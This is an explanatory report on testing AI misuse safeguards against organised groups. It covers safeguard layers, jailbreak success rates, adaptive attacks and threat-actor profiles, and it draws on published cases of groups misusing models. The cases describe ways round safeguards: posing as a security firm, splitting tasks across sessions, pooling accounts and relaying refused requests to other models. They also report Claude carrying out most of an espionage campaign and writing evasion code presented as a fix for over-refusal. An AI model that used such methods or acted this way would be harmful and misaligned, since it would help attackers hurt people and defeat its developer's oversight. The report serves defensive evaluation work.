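# Red-teaming AI safeguards against organised groups

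## What safeguard tests measure, and why the assumed attacker matters

A safeguard is a measure that stops users from getting harmful help from an AI system. Developers need safeguards because the same model that helps a chemist fix a failed experiment could help someone else make a weapon. Developers and outside evaluators test safeguards with a red team, meaning people or programs that play the attacker and look for weaknesses before real attackers find them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to war games in the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop game with red pieces for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought red teams into computer security in the 1980s. By the same account, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the practice when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but less than a year later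 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

The meaning of a red team's results depends on the attacker the team simulates. Suppose a test finds that 1% of harmful requests get past a model's safeguards, and that each try is an independent 1% draw. A person working alone who wants help making a toxic chemical and gives up after five tries has about a 5% chance of getting at least one answer. Ten people with the same goal, who share fifty accounts and make 500 tries in total, have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.99^500).

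Treating the 500 tries as independent is a rough assumption. It overstates the group's chances if the tries are near copies of one another, since a safeguard that blocks one will probably block the rest. It understates them if members share results, because everyone can then start from the first prompt that works. Either way, a 1% result is fairly reassuring about a lone user but provides almost no evidence about the group.

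### The layers around a hosted model

Most of the strongest models are hosted: they run on the developer's servers, and users reach them through an app or a programming interface. Hosting lets the provider add defences beyond the model's own training, as Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, point out. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are much harder to protect. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, attackers can cheaply strip out the trained-in refusals and disable added monitors, and the developer cannot patch copies that it no longer hosts. (The institute is a government body that has tested leading models since 2023.)

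*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible full set of safeguard layers for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The next layers are two classifiers, separate programs that sort text into harmful and harmless. One screens each request before the model receives it. The other checks the request and the answer together and can block the answer. Both log what they flag.

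Further safeguards apply to the account holder. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to open a new account. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning, then a ban. A human reviewer reads the worst logs and can report the user to the authorities. The developer also pays for reports of new weaknesses, buys them on black markets if a novice could afford them, and retrains the model and classifiers on them every 24 hours. Real deployments use similar safeguards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes human review alongside several classifiers that run at once during a conversation, each designed to detect a specific kind of harm.

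The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts these measures into three types by what they do:

- System safeguards stop someone who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Refusal training and classifiers belong here.
- Access safeguards keep threat actors off the system altogether, as identity checks and bans do.
- Maintenance safeguards keep the other two types effective over time. Bounties and patching are examples, and log review feeds both patching and bans.

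A group strains some of these safeguards more than others. Refusal training and single-request classifiers face much the same prompt whoever sends it, although a group can write more and better prompts. Bans are weakened far more, because a ban may well stop a person with one account and one identity, while a group with fifty accounts loses only one. On maintenance, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, observe that companies can usually fix a weakness once they learn of it. If a group keeps its discovery private, the developer can't fix the weakness until monitoring picks up the misuse.

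Testers often leave the account layers out of the main test because repeated bans would give the red team less time to look for weaknesses and make the results more erratic. Clymer and colleagues therefore run the main test without bans. They tell each red-teamer when they would have been banned and add hours to that person's score. A second red team works out how many hours to add by trying to get around the identity checks. Adding hours makes sense for a novice who has to start again after each ban. But a group that stocked up on accounts beforehand might lose only a few minutes, so the price of an account would be a better measure of what each ban costs the group.

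### Five steps, and the attacker assumed in the first

The UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers evaluate safeguards in five steps:

1. State the requirements. The developer turns a rule such as "no malicious cyber attacks" into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
2. Write a safeguards plan, which lists the system, access and maintenance safeguards that the developer intends to use.
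3. Document the evidence. This can include red-teaming of the whole system or of single components, runs over existing sets of harmful requests, and automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of the evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new attacks keep appearing after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down the justification, and let relevant outsiders criticise it.

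In the first step, the institute calls it "valuable" for the requirement to name the threat actors under consideration and any assumptions, but gives the point little emphasis. All the later steps depend on that choice, because nobody can judge whether the evidence is sufficient without knowing whom the safeguards have to stop.

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which follows the five steps, makes the dependence easy to see. Its assumed attacker is a novice, or "lone wolf": an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The annual risk with safeguards in place is then

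R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of time that attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after an attacker spends time t on it. Safeguards reduce the risk by making attackers spend extra hours on evasion, which lowers p(t) for any given t. An organised group changes several of these terms at once. Ten people can spend far more time than one, and if the way past the safeguards is reusable, they only need to find it once for all of them to use it.

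Smaller assumptions in the same safety case also depend on the attacker being a lone novice. The safety case argues that each red-teamer is more competent, on average, than an individual novice, but this leaves open whether one good red-teamer matches ten novices who divide the work. During the test, the developer patches weaknesses after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whereas after release it patches only every 24 hours, so the red team faces slightly stronger safeguards than real attackers will. Clymer and colleagues accept this gap because their hypothetical experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, but ten people working on separate parts of a problem could probably use thirty answers a day.

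The argument is meant to cover only novices, so none of this is a mistake in it. It also includes one collective effect, in which strangers may find and publish an attack that novices then use. In a simulation with example figures, risk took three months to cross the acceptable threshold after such an attack appeared, so a developer who responds within one month would be in time. That calculation does not cover a funded team that starts with its own specialists.

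### Jailbreaks and success rates

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that makes its safeguards fail. Some jailbreaks work for a single request, but a universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that unlocks most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cyber attacks, so it is the kind most worth a group's effort. By the time of its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, though the expert time needed ranged from minutes to hours.

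Studies define a "universal" jailbreak differently. Timm and colleagues require it to succeed on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five domains. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, a simple procedure that turns any question into one the model answers just as it would with no restrictions. A technique that works on 80% of chemistry requests meets the first definition but not the second, so counts from different studies are not directly comparable.

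The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a given attack gets a model to answer. To decide what counts as an answer, Timm and colleagues use three automated graders, which check whether a reply complies, whether it addresses the request, and whether it contains enough of the harmful content on a prepared list. Compared with human judgements, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so their counts are probably too low. Compliant replies are also not always useful. The UK AI Security Institute warns that they may be inaccurate, or too technical for a novice to follow. These flaws give some protection against a beginner, but much less against a group with a chemist who can spot the errors.

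The rate also depends on how the red team ran its campaign. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a team that makes one brilliant attempt, succeeds and stops, and so reports a 100% failure rate for the model. If the team had also made 99 failed attempts, the rate would be 1%, even though the model had the same weakness.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether any single technique works reliably, which matters when the attacker is a group. Suppose two models are each tested with 100 techniques, and each answers 1% of harmful requests overall. On the first model, every technique works for 1% of requests, while on the second, one technique always works and the other 99 never do. A casual user who picks a technique at random has the same chance of getting an answer from either model. A group that can try all 100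 will find the one that always works on the second model and then use it for every request.

The results that Timm and colleagues published in July 2026 look more like the second model. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from a stock of known building blocks, and 18 were universal against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced red-teamer then assembled 500 from the same stock, and 231 were universal. For SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, the counts were 63 of 1,000 and 385 of 500. Skill alone raised the share of universal jailbreaks from about 2% to 46% for Gemini and from 6% to 77% for Grok. Because only one person supplied that skill, the comparison does not measure teamwork, but it suggests how much a group gains by recruiting one specialist.

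### Static and dynamic attacks

All of those jailbreaks were static, meaning that the testers fixed them in advance and sent them unchanged. A dynamic attack, which many researchers call adaptive, uses the target's replies to improve the next attempt. Timm and colleagues classify an attack as dynamic only if the attacker searches for a working attack by trying attempts on the live target. They still count an attack as static if a language model rewrites it once without using any reply from the target, or if the attacker's follow-up messages in a conversation are scripted.

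Static tests take little effort to run and repeat, but they can greatly overstate how well a defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attackers' success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences, which mark out trusted text or repeat the user's instructions, let through as few as 1% of static attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Those two guard against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. Adaptive attacks on a defence against jailbreaks reached a 98% success rate. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 people, who succeeded in every scenario where they competed, while the static attacks succeeded in none.

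These experiments show that attackers can break the defences, but not how much effort it takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and do not try to measure how hard each break was. Wang and colleagues argue that tests with unlimited queries are unrealistic for hosted models, because each query in an adaptive search gives the developer another chance to notice the attack and ban the user or patch the weakness partway through. This objection is strong for an attacker with one account but weaker for a group that can spread the search over many accounts. Google's researchers make the related point in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that non-adaptive attacks provide a useful baseline but often miss what a resourceful adversary can do by adapting.

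Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol using static tests, but they say this does not guarantee security. They left out dynamic attacks because of the expense, while noting that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static ones tend to make little progress. The expense is a barrier for a casual user, but a group can split it among its members.

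### Two kinds of test compared

The table compares a test for casual misuse with a test for an organised adversary. Casual misuse means harmful requests from a person who spends little effort and gives up or moves on when refused. An organised adversary is several people who pursue a shared harmful goal and pool skills, money, accounts or techniques.

| | Test for casual misuse | Test for an organised adversary |
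|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One request or one conversation | The whole campaign, across every person, account and model that serves the goal |
| Effort | A few tries, over minutes or hours | Weeks or months, on a budget fixed to match the assumed group |
| Skills | Public jailbreaks and little subject knowledge | Jailbreaking specialists working with subject experts |
| Accounts | One, so a ban usually ends the attempt | Many, often with several providers, so a ban is a running cost |
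| Persistence | Stops or moves on after refusals | Learns from refusals and comes back after patches |
| Reuse of discoveries | Each attempt starts from scratch | One member's discovery serves everyone, for many requests |
| Measure of success | Attack success rate on a fixed set of requests | Whether the group completes the harmful task, at what cost, and how soon the developer notices |

Real attackers fall at many points between the two columns, so testers need a threat actor profile, a written statement of the people, skills, money and time that a test assumes. Budget is the easiest of these to get wrong. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that tests run on trivial sums may systematically underestimate well-funded adversaries. Estimates of how quickly protection weakens as attackers become more capable so far rest on judgement. *Beyond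 Training* (2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, including output filters and rate limits, and finds thirteen adequate against users with low capability, six against users with medium capability and three against the most capable. Its top tier means intelligence services and sophisticated criminal networks, so a dozen people with modest savings and one good chemist would probably fall somewhere in the middle.

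## How organised groups have misused AI models

Most of what the public knows about organised misuse comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe users they caught and banned. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had reported on more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds more than 40 cases, from state espionage to dating-app fraud. A realistic red-team test should resemble at least some of these cases.

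### Hacking teams

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which its model, Claude, did most of the hacking. It had first detected suspicious activity in mid-September, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, they got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive testing, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own. The Hacker News reported in *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) that some of the break-ins succeeded.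 Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and added new classifiers, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

A Chinese-speaking team described in Anthropic's 2026 report had a more elaborate structure. Its members probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. They ran five workstreams in parallel: break-ins, reconnaissance of foreign governments, a search for flaws in security products, malware development, and infrastructure for collecting intelligence. The workstreams shared tools, and a new session could use saved records to resume a campaign where the last one had stopped. Within a workstream, a lead AI agent often divided the work among many subagents. The team targeted roughly fifty organisations, and one workflow found more than a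 dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network equipment in a single month. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring, but does not say how it first noticed them.

Criminal groups can be much more loosely organised than this. Anthropic also disrupted several clusters of hackers it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. The affiliates used their own tools and methods, and specialised to some extent. One searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software supplier to reach the data of about 200 of its customers. When the affiliates found a victim's keys to an AI service, they used those too, and one stolen key supported attacks on other organisations for roughly three weeks. The key's rightful owner pays for this use, and it appears to come from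 them, so identity checks at sign-up do little to prevent it.

Groups also join forces for a single operation. The May 2026 issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes prominent criminals who partnered to plan a mass attack using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find and exploit the flaw, though it does not think the model was its own Gemini. The company does not say how it learned of the plan, but it found the flaw by analysing the attack code. It then worked with the software's maker to disclose the flaw, which may have kept the criminals from using it. As far as the account shows, no AI provider's safeguards helped stop the attack.

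### Scam centres and influence operations

Some scam centres divide their work like a sales company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely operating from Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men, with separate departments for lead generation, reception and supervision. Paid advertisements led each target to an AI chatbot posing as a receptionist. Workers using ChatGPT took over on Telegram, and a "mentor" then pressed the target for larger and larger payments. ChatGPT also translated between the Chinese-speaking supervisors and their Indonesian-speaking staff. OpenAI banned the accounts and estimates that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its evidence comes mostly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT.

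OpenAI found a second Cambodian network through a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that this network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes at the same time. Some of its users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to detention and escape attempts, so part of the workforce may have been trafficked.

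The largest organisation in these reports came to light through one ChatGPT account. In October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other status reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake social media accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own computers. OpenAI banned the user's account, but this was unlikely to stop an organisation of that size. The campaign against Takaichi achieved little. OpenAI found videos with single-digit views, and the user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts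 in the first few days.

Members of an influence operation aligned with the Iranian opposition group MEK shared an AI agent platform built on Claude. Its memory files held lists of banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, and one member added the movement's founding doctrine for others to reuse. This way of dividing the work is harder to spot because the members showed no visible signs of coordination and did not share account infrastructure. A search for common payment details or internet addresses could easily miss such a group, while a search for the same instructions in many accounts might find it. Anthropic found the operation through its own investigations and banned the accounts.

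### Weapons and biology

Only a few of the published cases involve weapons, but they are the most relevant to the harms that safeguard tests usually cover. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes. The members used Claude in place of software engineers and ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. They hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. The safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours it asked Claude why the rocket had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation software that works without Claude.

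The biology case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to change how it spreads and evades the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The scientists supplied the expertise, while the platform's developers got around Anthropic's restrictions. The developers had also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

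Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days, extended the fallback, and added a software test that failed if a prompt Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and the same research could help make vaccines. The case is better evidence of how a group gets around safeguards than of an attempt to build a weapon.

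### Accounts by the thousand

Many of these groups need a steady supply of accounts, and some have automated registration. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed one China-linked group trying to use a public script that registers premium AI accounts, passes the sign-up checks and then cancels the subscriptions. Another group used relay software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts so that members can share access and costs. Google notes that automated registration protects such groups from bans because they can easily replace banned accounts. Less skilled groups can buy access from resellers, many of whom deal in stolen keys.

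Operators used the largest pools in the public record to copy AI models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic says seven Chinese AI companies did it covertly with Claude. By Anthropic's count, operators affiliated with Alibaba made more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026.

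The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people, as these figures from Anthropic's report show:

| Operation | Accounts | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's relay of its own customers' requests to Claude | 5,380 | An AI company, through a proxy service |
| Alibaba's copying campaign, at its peak | More than 3,500 | People affiliated with an AI company |
| Zhipu's copying campaign, over ten days | 273 | An AI company |
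| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | 29 | One person |
| Surveillance tools for Iranian security agencies | 16 | Two linked units |
| Software for a Russian drone swarm | 9, of which 8 did only ordinary work | A small freelance team |
| Phone-interception platform for Mali's intelligence service | 1 | One consultant |

Traffic per account varies just as widely. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account, which should stand out. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day if it spread them evenly. Many ordinary users send more, so a limit on each account's usage would probably have caught Alibaba's traffic but missed Moonshot's.

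### Patterns across the cases

Almost every group has specialised roles, but AI agents now fill many of them. One French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, gained internal access to at least 14, and ran the campaign for a month using stolen keys. Anthropic concludes that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic also found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now distinguishes high-risk actors from low-risk ones. These findings somewhat weaken the case for treating groups as a separate category, since one person with agents can do work that used to require a team. But groups still have advantages that agents don't easily supply, such as laboratory access, a stock of verified identities and staff who can appear on a live video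 call.

Decomposition, or splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, is also common. OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts that each kept to one technical job, such as converting a browser extension or setting up a private network. This may have been ordinary division of labour, since OpenAI does not say the aim was concealment. A Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests were refused instead collected innocent-looking blocks of code, probably to assemble them elsewhere. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer but performed less consistently when the developer later spread the work over smaller sessions. Anthropic does not say what share of the split requests Claude refused.

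Once a technique works, groups reuse it. One of the companies copying Claude sent more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the company built a larger campaign on those that worked. Someone at a Chinese state security bureau wrote up a working method as a manual so that colleagues with no skill at prompting could use it too. The manual included a prompt that told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst.

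Bans rarely end an operation for good. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A Russian influence operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2024 later returned to ChatGPT to write for the same fake news sites, although it made far fewer images. Some groups plan for enforcement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a social media team, probably at a Chinese technology company with provincial government clients, that discussed creating backup social media accounts and keeping accounts' activity separate so that platforms would not notice the coordination. The same planning would work for AI accounts.

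Groups have several reasons for using more than one model. A Chinese app studio assigned models by ability: Claude played more than 4,700 fake dating profiles over two weeks, a smaller model suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third edited photographs. Zhipu switched models to get around safeguards. It tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up after the safeguards degraded the results. Its employees moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. A test confined to Fable would record that its safeguards worked, but would miss that the group carried on with other models.

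### What caught groups reveal about uncaught ones

These reports include only cases that a company detected and chose to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. The totals of 40 networks and 832 banned accounts therefore measure enforcement. Nobody outside the companies can calculate a rate of misuse from them, because nobody knows how many groups went unnoticed. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

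The first filter probably selects for careless groups. Several of those in the reports practically identified themselves. Iranian propagandists hid behind foreign phone numbers but then named their institutions in conversation with Claude. A Cambodian scammer asking ChatGPT for tax advice gave "scammer" as an occupation. Anthropic notes, in its discussion of biology, that openly malicious actors are often unsophisticated, and that more capable ones make their requests look beneficial. If so, a red team that copies the published cases will be somewhat worse at hiding than the groups that matter most. The published methods are best treated as the minimum a test should include.

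AI companies see only part of an operation, even when they catch the group behind it. They rarely observe what happens after text or code leaves their platform, and estimates of harm often rely on what the group said about itself. Some links became visible only when companies compared their findings. For example, OpenAI connected an influence operation it had banned to one that Anthropic exposed months later. The companies also have a stake in what they report. Anthropic's account of distillation concerns its competitors, and outsiders can't examine the logs behind it. Independent confirmation would therefore be useful, though the account shouldn't be dismissed without it.

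Whether these groups gained new abilities or only speed depends partly on the date. In October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers novel capabilities; they used ChatGPT to write and debug faster. The February 2026 issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* also described productivity gains. By May, Google had reported an AI-assisted zero-day. Anthropic's September report still says that none of the hacking cases it covered depended on an entirely novel technique, and attributes the change to cheaper labour.

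A model can give a group a new ability even when the technique is well known. One operator working for Chinese interests, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to run a recruitment effort in Syrian dialect over several days, with live translation of the replies. Compared with using an interpreter, Claude only made the work faster and cheaper, but an operator with no interpreter could not have done it at all without Claude. The relevant measure for a safeguard test is uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the tools they already had. Uplift depends on which specialists the assumed group lacks.

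## Describing the adversary before the test

A threat actor profile should be specific enough that two teams of testers who read it separately would build roughly the same test. Few of the descriptions that AI developers publish are nearly that specific. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies, as they stood on 21 April 2026. These policies set out how the companies will test for and manage severe risks from their models. The paper covers cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

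Magic, which develops coding models, gives one of the most specific descriptions. It worries about "a talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" who spends three months and $1 million of computing power on breaking critical infrastructure. A tester can work from that, although it doesn't specify whether the attacker has helpers. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and gives no sum of money or number of people. For weapons, Microsoft defines an expert as someone with a PhD-level education, but for cyber attacks it writes "low-skilled" without defining it. Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI describe no attacker for either harm. In the passages that Zhang quotes, only Anthropic and Meta explicitly describe the people misusing a model as a team, cell or group.

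Anthropic's higher threshold for weapons work used to concern "moderately resourced state programs", according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR. By April 2026 the phrase was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic revised the threshold again in May, and the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, the latest in METR's *Published company policies*, refers to "a well-resourced team". The stated level of resources rose from "moderately" to "well", but the attacker apparently shrank from a state programme to a team, so anyone comparing only those two words would misjudge which way the threshold had moved.

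The July version adds a helpful footnote, which gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. But elsewhere in the document Anthropic still writes "relatively small teams" without giving a headcount. Meta also replaced its policy in April 2026 but kept the undefined phrase "small cells of low or moderate skill actors". The other companies' wording above is as Zhang recorded it in April.

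Vague labels are a problem because testers have to turn them into numbers. If each try has a 1% chance of success, as in the earlier example, a model fails about 5% of tests that allow five tries and about 63% of tests that allow a hundred. Zhang asks which count better reflects an attacker's time and money, and a tester cannot tell from the label "low-skilled". "Well-resourced" is also vague, since one tester could reasonably take it to mean $50,000 and another $10 million.

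In February 2026 Anthropic said its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons focus mainly on "threat actors with relatively modest resources and expertise". It is unclear whether this includes a dozen people with $200,000 and one good chemist.

Zhang wants developers to set the adversary profile before the test, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise, a developer whose safeguards fail against a group with $1 million could decide afterwards that it had a poorer group in mind. Under the proposal, developers would publish full profiles in their safety policies and explain with each model release how their tests reflected them. An outside auditor would check the profiles and explanations, and could log the profiles and test results in a public registry.

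### Six attributes and their tiers

Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes, each divided into tiers. The codes in the table are Zhang's.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication: skill with AI models | S1 writes prompts in an existing interface; S2 runs its own copy of a model; S3 builds tools and workflows around models; S4 alters a model's weights; S5 makes breakthroughs in the field | STIX, a standard vocabulary for describing hackers, checked against AI courses |
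| Prior domain knowledge: expertise in the harmful field, without AI | P1 none; P2 knows the concepts and can follow a protocol; P3 can plan an approach; P4 does the work and fixes problems unaided; P5 has intuitive mastery | Research on how people acquire skills and on expertise in weapons programmes |
| Organisational capacity | C1 one person, or up to four who share all the work; C2 about 4–12 people with an informal leader; C3 12–30 with defined roles; C4 30–100 under central command; C5 100 or more, with knowledge that outlasts any member | A model of terrorist organisation applied to 254 cases from 1970 to 2007, and studies of lone attackers |
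| Operational infrastructure | I1 publicly available resources; I2 restricted resources that somebody else controls; I3 purpose-built resources of its own; I4 large, sustained facilities | The Diamond Model, a framework for analysing computer intrusions |
| Financial capacity | F1 under $1,000; F2 up to $50,000; F3 up to $1 million; F4 up to $10 million; F5 more | Costs of past attacks, checked against current prices |
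| Time horizon | T1 under a day; T2 up to a week; T3 up to a month; T4 up to six months; T5 longer | Planning times of terrorist attacks, and how long hackers go undetected |

Domain knowledge largely determines what an attacker wants from a model. A novice needs the model to fill gaps, while an expert might use it as a collaborator or to work faster. The upper tiers of domain knowledge depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing a job and can't fully write down. Research on biological weapons programmes, which Zhang draws on, identifies a lack of tacit knowledge as a main reason such programmes fall short. A model that is good at reciting textbook facts may therefore help a P2 attacker much less than you would expect from its test scores.

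Infrastructure covers what the attacker already has, while money covers what they could still buy. The infrastructure tiers separate access from control. A student who uses a university laboratory is at I2 because the university can withdraw access, while a group with a private laboratory is at I3.

The money tiers have the most concrete benchmarks. In a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all the plots cost less than $50,000, which puts them at F2 or below. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, near the top of F3. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme, well into F5. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because records of such expensive operations are rare.

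The evidence on how long physical attacks take to plan comes from 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates. About 5% of the plots took less than a day, and 98% took less than three years. For hacking, the security company Mandiant found that in 2025 intruders typically spent 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them.

### A list of values, not a rank

A completed profile lists six values, one per attribute, and the tiers allow 12,500 different profiles. Zhang gives two examples. The first, coded [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4], is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone for several months, with training in microbiology, the use of a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000. The second, coded [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2], is a criminal gang of five that has moderate funds and decent technical skills but knows little about its targets and wants a quick payoff.

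A biology researcher and a gang would both pass for "moderately capable", but they call for different tests. The researcher already knows the biology, so testers should find out whether the model helps with planning and organising the work. The gang lacks that knowledge, so testers should find out whether the model supplies it over several sessions. If each attacker were described only by a single score, a developer might miss this difference and run the same test for both.

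The codes are less reliable than they look. The researcher is coded S2, but has minimal experience beyond consumer chat interfaces, which fits S1 better. The gang is coded I3, which requires owning and controlling the infrastructure, but it rents its servers. If Zhang can be a tier out, independent testers probably will be too. A profile should therefore state the facts ("five people, rented servers, $200,000") beside each code. Zhang also allows ranges, such as T1–T3 for anyone who gives up within a month, which avoid false precision when testers are unsure.

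### RAND's levels and the STIX vocabulary

The best-known alternative is a single ladder. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five levels of "operational capacity" for attackers who want to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work:

1. amateurs
2. professionals making opportunistic attempts
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
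4. standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions
5. top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions

Each level combines headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. An attacker at level 2, for example, might be one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the report covers 38 distinct attack methods and estimates how feasible each is for different attackers. A ladder of levels suits that purpose because stealing weights is mostly a hacking problem and a defender has to choose one overall level of security. RAND researchers have since reused the five-level approach in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which deals with theft of research secrets.

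The ladder fits misuse of a hosted model less well, because an attacker can just open an account. A group with an excellent virologist and no hackers might barely reach level 1 at stealing weights, yet be among the most worrying users of a model that answers questions about viruses. Google DeepMind similarly expects, in its safety policy, that the attackers who would gain most from AI help with weapons are unlikely to pose a theft threat at RAND's level 3. A rating of domain knowledge also has to specify the domain, since the same virologist could be P5 in biology and P1 in hacking.

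STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a language that security teams use to share information about cyber threats, is closer to a list of values. The standards body OASIS maintains it. *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) defines thirteen types of attacker, such as activist, spy and crime syndicate, plus seven roles and seven levels of sophistication. A separate scale, *Attack Resource Level*, runs from an individual through clubs and teams to a government. OASIS rates skill and resources separately because a highly skilled attacker may have almost no resources and an unskilled one may have those of an organised crime ring.

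The skill scale stops separating skill from resources near the top. OASIS describes "innovators" as typically well-funded professionals who work in teams, and reserves the highest level, "strategic", for state actors. A brilliant attacker who works alone with little money therefore has no obvious place above "expert". STIX also has no tiers for money or time that a tester could turn into a budget, since analysts mainly use it to label attackers they are already tracking.

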